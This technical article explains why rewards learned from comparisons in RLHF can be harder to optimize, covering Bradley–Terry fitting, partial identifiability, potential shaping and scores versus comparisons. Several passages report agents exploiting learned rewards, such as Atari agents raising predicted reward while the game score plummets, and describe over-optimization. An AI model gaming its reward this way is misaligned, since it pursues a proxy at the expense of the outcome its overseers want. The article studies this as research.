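# Why rewards learned from comparisons can be harder to optimize than the rewards behind them

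## From comparisons to a reward that an agent can maximize

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward function. But someone who could never define a good backflip in terms of joint angles can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Reward learning from comparisons uses such choices. Engineers collect a few hundred or many thousand of them, fit a model that gives higher scores to the preferred behavior, and train the agent on those scores. When people make the choices, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

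Training an agent on a reward learned from comparisons sometimes works less well than training it on the reward behind those comparisons. The agent may improve more slowly, or two runs with identical settings may end with very different results. This can happen even when the learned reward ranks behaviors correctly.

### States, actions and returns

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 at every step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or more often into a probability for each action. In much more complex problems, the policy is a neural network.

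The agent's goal is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on. Usually a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. Suppose the room is at 65°F. Switching the heater on now brings rewards of 0, 1, 1, 1 over four steps, and waiting a step first brings 0, 0, 1, 1. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 2.44 and 1.54. A policy that flips a coin at 65°F gets 1.99 on average. The *advantage* of an action is how much its return exceeds the policy's average return from the same state, so "on" has an advantage of +0.45 and "off" has −0.45.

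*Policy gradient* methods work directly with advantages. Write θ for the policy's parameters and π_θ(a|s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. After trying an action, the algorithm changes θ by an amount proportional to

$$A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The advantage A determines whether θ moves along that direction or against it, and how far. In real training, the algorithm estimates advantages from a limited number of sampled runs, so the estimates are noisy. Lambert points out that they are noisier when rewards are sparse.

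A learned reward affects the policy only through these estimates. Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy and still produce updates that differ in size and noise during training.

### The pipeline, in order

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. The system records the current policy acting in the environment, picks pairs of *segments* lasting one to two seconds, and shows each pair to a person as two video clips. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. A neural network called the *reward model* takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Training adjusts the network so that its output tends to add up to a higher total over the clips people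 preferred. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the network's output instead of a reward from the environment.

These steps all run at the same time, with people judging new clips while the policy trains. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair. The experiments used 700 human judgments for a robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game.

Other versions alternate between training the policy and updating the reward model. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the policy first imitates expert play. The protocol then repeats a loop of training the policy for a fixed number of steps, collecting labels for new 25-step clips of its behavior, and updating the reward model. The largest budget was 6,800 labels, 500 of them from before the loop. Repeating the loop matters because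 a better policy reaches situations that no early clip contained, where the reward model is extrapolating.

The procedure is simpler for language models. The state is a prompt, and in the usual setup the whole answer counts as one action, which ends the episode. The judge compares two answers to the same prompt. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the complete answer, and there is normally no discounting. The basic recipe goes through the stages once. InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe that ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and then 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Because the policy starts out as a capable language model, the training objective usually also penalizes drifting far from that starting point.

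Christiano and colleagues describe their approach as one that "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". This separation makes the learned reward easier to study. Once a reward model exists, training the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so an experimenter can run the same algorithm on another reward and compare the results.

### From a choice to a loss

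Fitting rewards to choices requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Let R(A) be the total of the reward model's outputs over the steps of segment A, or its single output for answer A. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

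The second form is the logistic function of the difference between the totals, so it depends only on that difference. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points giving the odds that one beats the other.

To fit the model, the algorithm minimizes the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the actual labels. For one pair the loss is

$$L = -\mu \log P(A \succ B) - (1-\mu) \log P(B \succ A),$$

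where μ is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B, and ½ for a tie. The full loss adds this up over all the pairs.

In two three-step clips of the thermostat, the room stays within two degrees of 70°F throughout clip A but strays for one step in clip B. A reward model that has the thermostat's reward exactly right gives the clips totals of 3 and 2, so it predicts that the judge prefers A with probability e³/(e³ + e²) ≈ 20.1/27.5 ≈ 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the judge chooses A and −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the judge chooses B. If the judge chooses A, a training step on this pair raises A's total and lowers B's in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to the judge choosing B.

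People also click the wrong button sometimes, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71. The adjustment matters much more on a pair with a huge gap, where one careless answer would otherwise produce a very large loss.

The alternative is to have the judge give each item a score, y, and to fit the scores by squared error:

$$(R(A) - y_A)^2 + (R(B) - y_B)^2.$$

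Suppose two items have scores of 3 and 2 and the model outputs 13 and 12. Each output is off by ten, so the total squared error is 200. The Bradley–Terry loss for the same outputs is 0.31, exactly as it would be for 3 and 2, because it depends only on the gap between them, which is still 1. This loss is fitted to comparisons, which record which of two items is better but not how good either one is on a scale.

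*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a hybrid loss that keeps the numerical scores but fits the difference between them, ((R(A) − R(B)) − (y_A − y_B))². If y_A is 1 higher than y_B, outputs of 13 and 12 give a loss of zero. Lee, Kim and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on whether pairing helps as mixed. Christiano and colleagues, for example, found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting the segments' total rewards on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

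### What "harder to optimize" means

The *target reward* is the reward function that generated the labels. Human judges may not have such a function, and if they do, researchers can't observe it. For experiments, researchers often replace the judge with a program that computes a known reward for both segments and picks the segment with the larger total. They can then test the learned reward directly by training some agents on it and others on the target reward, and grading all of them by their return under the target reward. The learned reward is unsuitable for grading because its units are arbitrary. It is harder to optimize if agents trained on it need more steps to reach a given return under the target reward, vary more between random seeds, or level off at a lower return.

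Christiano and colleagues ran this test and saw all of these symptoms, though on different tasks. On eight robotics tasks with 700 program-generated labels, average performance nearly matched training on the target reward, but training tended to be "less stable and higher variance". On the Atari games Seaquest and Qbert, the agents got near the level of those trained on the target reward but took longer. They never reached that level on Space Invaders or Breakout. The published curves average only five runs per robotics task and three per Atari game, so they are weak evidence about spread.

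Newer experiments tend to use more seeds. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) compared training algorithms over ten seeds with 95% confidence intervals. On most tasks, they summarized each learning curve, which plotted return against environment steps, by the area under it. This measure is convenient, but it mixes learning speed with final return, so an agent that quickly levels off at a mediocre return can score as well as one that slowly reaches a high return. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, averages only the middle half of the runs because, it says, outlier runs are common in this kind of training. This gives a steadier picture of the typical run but discards the spread needed to judge reliability.

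### A hard landscape and a wrong optimum

A separate problem is that a reward can have its maximum in the wrong place. Suppose every clip the judges compared came from a cold room. A reward model could fit all their choices by giving a higher reward for every extra degree. An agent would quickly learn to maximize that reward by leaving the heater on until the room was unbearable.

Now suppose the reward is 1 if the room stays within two degrees of 70°F for a full day, and 0 otherwise. A thermostat that keeps the room in range all day gets the highest possible reward, as it should. But a thermostat that starts by acting at random will almost never keep the room in range for a full day, so nearly all of its runs get a reward of 0 and it has almost nothing to learn from.

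The *optimization landscape* is expected reward as a function of the policy's parameters. The reward for extra degrees has a steep landscape, but the policy that maximizes it is the wrong one. The all-day reward is maximized by the right policy, but the landscape around that maximum is flat.

Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful Atari runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward dramatically while the game score plummeted. The optimization worked, but the learned reward had the wrong optimum. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder case in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played endless volleys. Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimization,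 in which the reward model's score keeps improving while actual quality peaks and then declines.

Plotting the agent's return under both the learned reward and the target reward helps to distinguish the two problems. If the learned return climbs but the target return does not, the learned reward's maximum is probably in the wrong place. If the learned return hardly changes, the agent is failing to optimize the learned reward. Either problem can produce a low plateau in the target return. The curves for Space Invaders and Breakout show only the target reward, so we can't tell from them which problem those agents had.

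### Why the learned reward might do worse

When people supply the labels, Ibarz and colleagues list four possible explanations for a bad result: the reward model fails to fit the data, the agent fails to maximize the learned reward, the person mislabels clips, or the person wants something other than a high game score. Computing the labels from the target reward eliminates the two human causes. The researchers then plotted learned reward against target reward over the same stretches of play. The two matched reasonably well in most games, so the researchers ruled out a failure to fit. The remaining explanation is that the agent fails to maximize a learned reward that looks right.

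That inference is somewhat hasty, because the plots used policies from finished, successful runs, and for program-generated labels the most successful seed. They show that the rewards agree in the situations a good player reaches, but not that they agree on the clumsy early play a policy has to learn from. Another possible explanation is that the reward model keeps changing while the agent trains on it. The frozen models are evidence against this, because they did not do significantly better in any game than models that kept updating.

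There is also a theoretical reason to think a correct ranking is not enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs the current policy produces, which is called low *reward variance*.

Still, a learned reward is not always the worse one to train on. With 1,400 program-generated labels, the robots of Christiano and colleagues did slightly better than robots trained on the target reward itself. The researchers' guess is that the learned reward was better shaped, because it paid for behavior that typically leads to high reward later. (Potential shaping is a way of adding such early payments without changing which policies are best.)

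Suppose the labels come from a known target reward, the judge makes no mistakes, and the reward model ranks behaviors just as the target reward does. The same algorithm might still do worse with the learned reward than with the target, because the labels record only which item was better. A policy gradient also depends on how much better it was and on which steps the reward arrives, so the reward model has to supply both without labels for either.

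## What comparisons determine about a reward and what they leave open

Even with unlimited comparisons, several reward functions may fit every label equally well, in which case the reward is only *partially identifiable*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible for each of several kinds of data. A reward model could learn any of them. Some have a different best policy from the target reward, and others have the same best policy but make it much harder to train a policy.

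### Sorting reward functions into classes

Suppose the target reward gives the thermostat 1 for each step in range and 0 for each step outside it. A second reward function gives 11 and 10 instead. If the judge only compares clips of equal length, both functions lead to the same choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. A third function, which gives 0 in range and 1 outside, leads to the opposite choices, and the labels soon rule it out.

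Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂). With enough data, a reasonable learning algorithm finds a reward function in the same class as the target. Which one it finds depends on things other than the labels, such as the network's architecture and starting weights.

Whether that matters depends on what the engineer wants from the reward. Let g(R) be the thing to compute, for example the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

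$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Over a day of fixed length, the reward function that gives 11 and 10 has the same best thermostat policy as the true reward, but it is useless for predicting the day's total reward because it overstates the reward at every step by 10.

### What a judge's mistakes reveal

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks the better of two thermostat clips with totals of 3 and 2 about 73% of the time. If the totals are 3 and 0, the figure rises to 95%. Someone who shows each pair to the judge 1,000 times, and sees about 731 and 953 correct choices, can work backwards from the proportion p to the gap between the totals:

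$$R(A) - R(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This gives gaps of about 1 and 3. A judge who never made a mistake would pick the better clip all 1,000 times in both cases, so we couldn't infer the size of either gap from the labels.

Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that noisy comparisons of *fragments* determine the reward of every step that can occur. A fragment is a segment of any length, including zero steps. When the judge compares a one-step fragment with an empty one, which has a return of 0, the gap is simply the reward of that step:

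$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here b measures the judge's consistency, so a judge with a larger b makes fewer mistakes on the same gap. The only rewards the comparisons don't determine are those for impossible steps, such as the room jumping from 40°F to 70°F at once.

The proof requires knowing b, which measures the judge's consistency. The usual loss sets b to 1. If the judge's actual b is 2, the fitted reward converges to twice the target reward, so in practice the labels determine the reward's scale only relative to the judge's consistency.

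Comparisons of whole runs determine less. With enough noisy labels, they fix the return of every run up to one common constant, but not how that return is divided among the steps. The reward can still change by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The potential Φ assigns a number to every state, with 0 for states that end the run. According to the theorem, Φ can be any potential that has the same value, k, in all the starting states. The rewards of steps that no run reaches are also undetermined. If the judge reported the exact return of every run instead, k would have to be 0, which would fix the common constant but nothing else.

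Inferring the size of a reward gap from comparisons depends on the judge's mistakes becoming rarer along exactly the assumed curve as the gap grows. A judge who answers at random one time in ten and otherwise always picks the better clip is right 95% of the time whether the gap is 1 or 3, so the error rate gives no information about the gap's size.

### What a judge who never errs leaves open

In many experiments, programs replace the human judges and always pick the fragment with the larger total reward, so their labels show which total is larger but not by how much. Comparisons between fragments of different lengths can recover some of this missing information, but how much depends on the environment.

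Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant never changes such labels. Reordering the rewards of single steps, or turning a zero reward into a nonzero one or the reverse, always changes some of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity in the reward lies between these two bounds, and they construct an environment for each bound.

In one environment, the agent stays in a single state and has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. For γ = 0.9, taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the same as taking the second action once. The judge calls this a tie, and any reward function that preserves the tie must give the second action 1.9 times the reward of the first, which leaves only the scale open. In the other environment, the first step gives a positive reward and every later step gives none, so any positive amount produces the same order.

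Knowing the order of outcomes by reward is not always enough to find the best policy. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 4 and a coin flip that gives 10 or 0, after which the run ends. The coin flip is worth 5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 5 instead of 10, the coin flip would be worth only 2.5, and the agent should take the 4. The order is the same in both cases, with 0 below 4 and 4 below the prize, so a judge who never errs gives the same labels. A Bradley–Terry judge would reveal the difference by preferring the prize to the 4 in 99.8% of comparisons in the first case and 73% in the second.

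Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues examined, including noisy comparisons, are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons of fragments are an exception in some environments. If nothing in the environment is random, the order of whole runs is enough to identify the best run. But the policy itself acts at random during training, and a policy gradient averages over its actions, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. For example, a half-trained policy that gets 10 in half of its runs and 0 in the rest has a higher average than a policy that always gets 4. If the 10 were a 6, the order of the runs would be the same, but the policy that always gets 4 would have the higher average.

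In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) fit rewards under both assumptions about the judge. For error-free labels, they replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a linear program that searches for reward-feature weights consistent with every preference. They note that all such weights can rank one trajectory above another while the gap between the two ranges from 1 to 10,000. They treat such a pair as settled and ask about other pairs instead. This suits their measure of alignment, a rank correlation, but an agent trained on a gap of 1 gets very different updates from one trained on a gap of 10,000.

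The table sets out the results for an unlimited number of comparisons.

| What the judge compares | Kind of judge | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of every length | Bradley–Terry, with known b | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Whole runs | Bradley–Terry, with known b | Potential shaping with one value k in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Fragments of every length | Never errs | Scale and rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of single-step rewards and keeps zeros at zero |
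| Whole runs | Never errs | At least scale, potential shaping as above, and rewards of unreachable steps; in some environments, more |
| Gambles over whole runs | Never errs, and goes by average return | Exactly scale, potential shaping as above, and rewards of unreachable steps |

In the last row, the judge might choose between run B for certain and a coin flip between runs A and C. Such choices can be used to recover the magnitudes even if the judge makes no mistakes, because they show how much better A is than B compared with how much worse C is than B. This is the standard way to measure utility in economics.

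The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and a judge whose behavior matches the model exactly. Later work relaxes these conditions, but for rewards inferred from demonstrations rather than comparisons. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how wrong the assumed model of behavior can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

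### Adding a constant to every step

Nobody shows people an empty clip and asks whether one second of robot motion is better than nothing. In practice, the clips in a pair normally have the same length, and then a constant per step cancels. Adding 2 to every reward raises the totals of two five-step clips by 10 each and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Comparing a five-step clip with a ten-step clip would expose the constant, because it adds 10 to one total and 20 to the other. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on fragment length to future work, so their theorem for fragments doesn't cover the usual setup. (Equal lengths also create some ambiguity about which step inside a segment earned the reward.)

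The constant can reverse the best policy when the agent's behavior affects how long an episode lasts. Suppose a task costs 1 per step until the agent reaches a goal 10 steps away, which ends the episode. An agent that never gets there stops after 100 steps. With no discounting, the returns are

$$\text{arriving: } 10 \times (-1) = -10, \qquad \text{lingering: } 100 \times (-1) = -100.$$

Arriving is better by 90. After adding 2 per step, every step pays +1:

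$$\text{arriving: } 10 \times (+1) = +10, \qquad \text{lingering: } 100 \times (+1) = +100.$$

If the reward model gives +1 for each step before the goal, lingering is better by 90, and an agent that optimizes this reward well will avoid the goal. The labels don't rule out this reward model, because every step before the goal has the same true penalty. The judge therefore calls any two equal-length clips from that part of the task a tie, and the reward model fits those ties perfectly.

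Smaller constants are harmful too. Adding 0.9 per step gives returns of −1 and −10, so arriving is still better, but only by 9. Adding exactly 1 makes every return 0 and leaves the agent with nothing to learn. Subtracting the average reward, a common form of normalization, would have the same effect here.

The problem disappears if the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. If the agent waits there until step 100, with a target reward of 0 per step, adding 2 to all 100 steps gives 10 × 1 + 90 × 2 = 190 for arriving and still 100 for lingering. The difference is 90, the same as under the target reward.

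Skalse and colleagues show that adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of potential shaping when rewards are discounted and episodes never end. If the potential Φ is the same in every state, shaping adds (γ − 1)Φ to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 adds 2. This equivalence fails when episodes end, because the potential of a final state must be 0 and so Φ can't be −20 everywhere.

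### Adding a term that depends only on the prompt

The judge of a language model compares answers to the same prompt, and the judge's choices depend on the gaps between those answers' rewards. A reward model can therefore add 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and subtract 3 from the reward of every answer to another without changing those gaps. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x.

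They also prove that this term has no effect on the best policy under the usual training objective, which combines reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the starting ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For this objective, the best policy has an exact formula:

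$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by e^{f(x)/β}, so the factor cancels.

For example, suppose the starting model gives two answers a probability of ½ each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy gives the first answer a probability of e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. With rewards of 6 and 5, the probability is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵), again about 0.73. But with rewards of 2 and 0, it rises to 0.88. Scale does change the best policy here, because a larger gap between the rewards justifies moving further from the starting model. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

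A reward term that depends only on the prompt can still make training harder. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that such terms don't change the Bradley–Terry loss but do affect PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard policy gradient algorithm for language models. PPO trains a second network to predict the average reward for each prompt and uses these predictions to estimate advantages. The second network therefore has to learn the term's value for every prompt, even though it doesn't affect which answer is better.

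The effect is easy to calculate for a policy that chooses between two answers with a single parameter θ and currently picks each with probability ½. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the good answer and −0.5 for the bad one. If their rewards are 1 and 0 and the predicted average is 0, the update is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 after the good answer and −0.5 × 0 = 0 after the bad one, which averages 0.25. Adding 100 to both rewards changes the updates to +50.5 and −50. They still average 0.25, but it would take a great many samples to estimate that average accurately. Once the network correctly predicts the average reward (0.5 before the addition, 100.5 after), the update is exactly 0.25 for both answers.

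Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling two answers per prompt and using only the difference between their rewards, which cancels the offset. In their experiments, this method got more reward than PPO for the same drift from the starting model. It also drops the second network and updates the model on whole answers rather than single tokens, so we can't attribute the improvement to cancelling the offset alone.

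### Why potential shaping preserves the best policy

When the target reward arrives only at the end of a long task, engineers often add rewards for progress. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that early attempts at this could change the best policy. If the agent got a bonus for entering an area and lost nothing for leaving it, it could collect more reward by going back there repeatedly. Potential shaping removes the gain from such loops by subtracting reward when the agent leaves a good state as well as adding it when the agent enters one.

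Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that for any potential Φ, the rewards

$$R(s,a,s') \quad\text{and}\quad R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

have the same optimal policies. They also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive constant, any other transformation can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless we assume something more about the environment.

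The first part follows from adding up the shaped rewards over a run of N steps, where r_t is the original reward at step t:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left( r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because entering the state at step 3 adds γ³Φ(s₃) and leaving it subtracts the same amount, as happens at every state between the first and the last. This leaves only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so −Φ(s₀) shifts the return of every run from there equally. If the run never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. If it does end, the potential of its last state has to be zero. Shaping then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it preserves the full ranking of policies, not just which one is best.

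Grześ gives an example of what can happen when the potential isn't zero at the end of a run. One action ends the run with a reward of 0 in a state with a potential of 1,000. Another ends it with a reward of 100 in a state with a potential of 10. If the state before them has a potential of 0, shaping turns these rewards into 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse action gets the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ adds that a time limit also ends a run, so the potential has to be zero wherever the limit stops the agent. An engineer who writes the shaping by hand can set it to zero there, but in a learned reward the potential is mixed into the output of a neural network, and there is no separate Φ to set.

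Shaping also leaves every advantage unchanged. Skalse and colleagues show that it lowers both the expected return of each action in state s and the policy's average return from s by Φ(s), so the difference between them, the advantage, stays the same. An algorithm given the exact advantages would make the same updates on the original and shaped rewards. In practice, algorithms have to estimate the advantages, so shaping can affect how fast they learn.

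### One corridor with a sparse and a dense reward

In a simple example, an agent starts at the left end of a corridor, with a goal four steps to the right. Moving left at the left wall leaves the agent where it is. The sparse reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to walk straight to the goal, which gives a return of 0.9³ = 0.729.

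We can make a dense version by setting each cell's potential to the best return available from it, and the goal's potential to 0. The table gives the reward for a step from each cell, rounded to three decimals.

| Steps to goal | Potential | Sparse, right | Sparse, left | Dense, right | Dense, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
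| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |

For instance, a step left from the cell next to the goal gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The best policy is still to walk right, and the return of every run is lower by 0.729, but the dense reward penalizes every wrong step immediately.

A simple algorithm called Q-learning shows the effect on speed. It keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each cell, starting at 0. After every step, it replaces the estimate for the action the agent just took with the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next cell. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate and flips a coin if the estimates are equal.

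On the sparse reward, the first run is a random walk that takes 20 steps on average. When the agent reaches the goal, it learns only that moving right is good in the last cell. In the second run, it learns the same about the cell before that, and so on back to the start. The first four runs take 46 steps on average, compared with 16 for an agent that always moves right. In a corridor of ten steps, the first run would take 110 on average.

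On the dense reward, a single step left from any cell gives that action a negative estimate, while the estimate for moving right stays at 0, so the agent never steps left from the same cell twice. It takes at most four steps left during training, one from each cell, and these add at most seven steps to the total.

This is a best case, because the potential already contains the solution. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as giving the agent better initial estimates. An agent trained on the sparse reward with the potentials as its initial estimates makes the same updates as one trained on the dense reward with initial estimates of zero.

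A bad potential makes learning harder instead. If all the signs in the potential column are reversed, every step left earns a small bonus. An agent whose first move happens to be left will get 0.073 for walking into the wall, and will keep doing it forever unless it sometimes tries other actions at random. Walking to the goal is still the best policy, because it brings 1.458, while the bonuses at the wall never add up to more than 0.729.

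All three rewards give the same gap in return between any two whole runs, so a judge who compares whole runs would label them the same way under each reward, with or without mistakes. The reward model could therefore learn any of the three. Comparisons of shorter clips distinguish the rewards. For one-step clips that start two steps from the goal, a Bradley–Terry judge has no preference under the sparse reward but prefers the step to the right 54% of the time under the dense one.

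This complicates the guess by Christiano and colleagues that their robots did slightly better when trained on a learned reward because that reward was better shaped. Their labels compared short clips, and shaping generally changes how such clips compare. The better shaping would therefore have to come from the reward model fitting the labels imperfectly, rather than from anything the labels left undetermined. Human labels are different because people tend to reward progress toward a goal even when the target reward is sparse, and a reward model can learn that shaping directly from their labels.

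### Which ambiguities change the best policy

| Change to the reward | Does the best policy change? | Can training become easier or harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant per step, episodes of fixed length or without end | No | Yes |
| Constant per step, agent can affect episode length | It can | Yes |
| Prompt-only term | No | Yes, unless the algorithm cancels it exactly |
| Potential shaping, zero where a run ends | No | Yes |
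| Potential shaping, not zero where a run ends | It can | Yes |
| Scale, no KL penalty | No | Yes, because every update changes size |
| Scale, with a KL penalty | Yes, in general | Yes |
| Different spacing, same order | It can, if outcomes are random | Yes |
| Rewards of impossible steps | No | No |

The rewards of impossible steps matter only if the environment changes and those steps become possible. Steps that can occur but never appeared in a clip are more of a concern. The theorems assume that the judge sees every possible fragment many times, but a real dataset covers only what earlier policies did. The labels don't directly constrain the reward for steps outside the dataset, and the agent may well take those steps during training.

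Real reward models also contain errors that shaping cannot explain. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) took a reward of 1 for a goal square in a 10-by-10 grid, shaped it with several different potentials, and searched for a further potential that would simplify the result. They recovered something close to the original each time. When they ran the same search on reward models trained on program-generated comparisons, the results remained very noisy. The models therefore differed from the target by more than shaping, and an agent would have had to train on the noise as well.

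## Choosing between comparisons and numerical scores

Comparisons don't fully determine the reward, so an engineer could ask the judge for numerical scores instead. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than scores, especially when judging robots. But a program that computes the target reward can supply either kind of label, so researchers can fit one reward model to comparisons and another to scores, then see which trains better agents. Few such direct tests exist, and they don't show that rewards fitted to comparisons are generally harder to optimize.

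### Turning comparisons back into scores

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked whether learning becomes harder because comparisons contain less information than scores. They proved that for a wide range of problems the agent needs no extra experience. Their proof uses a procedure that sits between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

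1. Run a random policy once and keep that run as a reference.
2. Keep a list of all the reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far.
3. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new run, check whether the functions on the list nearly agree on how much better or worse it is than the reference. If they do, return that difference as the reward.
4. If they don't, ask the judge to compare the new run with the reference many times. Convert the proportion of wins into a gap, return the gap as the reward, and remove the functions that fit the gaps measured so far too poorly.

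With a Bradley–Terry judge, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of wins. The algorithm's guarantee then holds with the same number of runs as on the target reward. The number of questions the judge must answer depends on how complicated the possible reward functions are, not on how long the agent trains.

The theorem assumes that the target is on the initial list and that the algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward. It also assumes that the engineer knows the curve that links reward gaps to the judge's choices, and that this curve is never flat. Wang, Liu and Jin show that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the curve is unknown or the judge never errs. The judge never erred in the earlier example of choosing between a sure 4 and a coin flip for 10.

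A nearly flat curve also increases the number of questions needed. In the theorem, this number grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve over all possible gaps. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.197 at a gap of 1, so 1/α² is about 26. At a gap of 10, the slope is 0.000045 and 1/α² is about 490 million. The theorem gives only an upper bound, but distinguishing a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 does take a huge number of questions, because a Bradley–Terry judge picks the worse of two runs 10 apart only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

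The procedure therefore shifts work from the agent to the judge. In practice, engineers fit a neural network to a limited number of answers, one per question, instead of asking people the same question thousands of times. They then train the agent on the network's output with algorithms that have no such guarantee. Experiments are needed to find out whether comparisons make training harder under those conditions.

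### Scores against comparisons on robots and Atari games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by changing one part of their system. The labeling program gave the exact total reward of a segment instead of choosing between two segments, and they fitted the reward model to these totals by squared error. They used 700 labels per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game, with the same small number of runs as in their main experiments. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks. On Atari, the two methods often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better.

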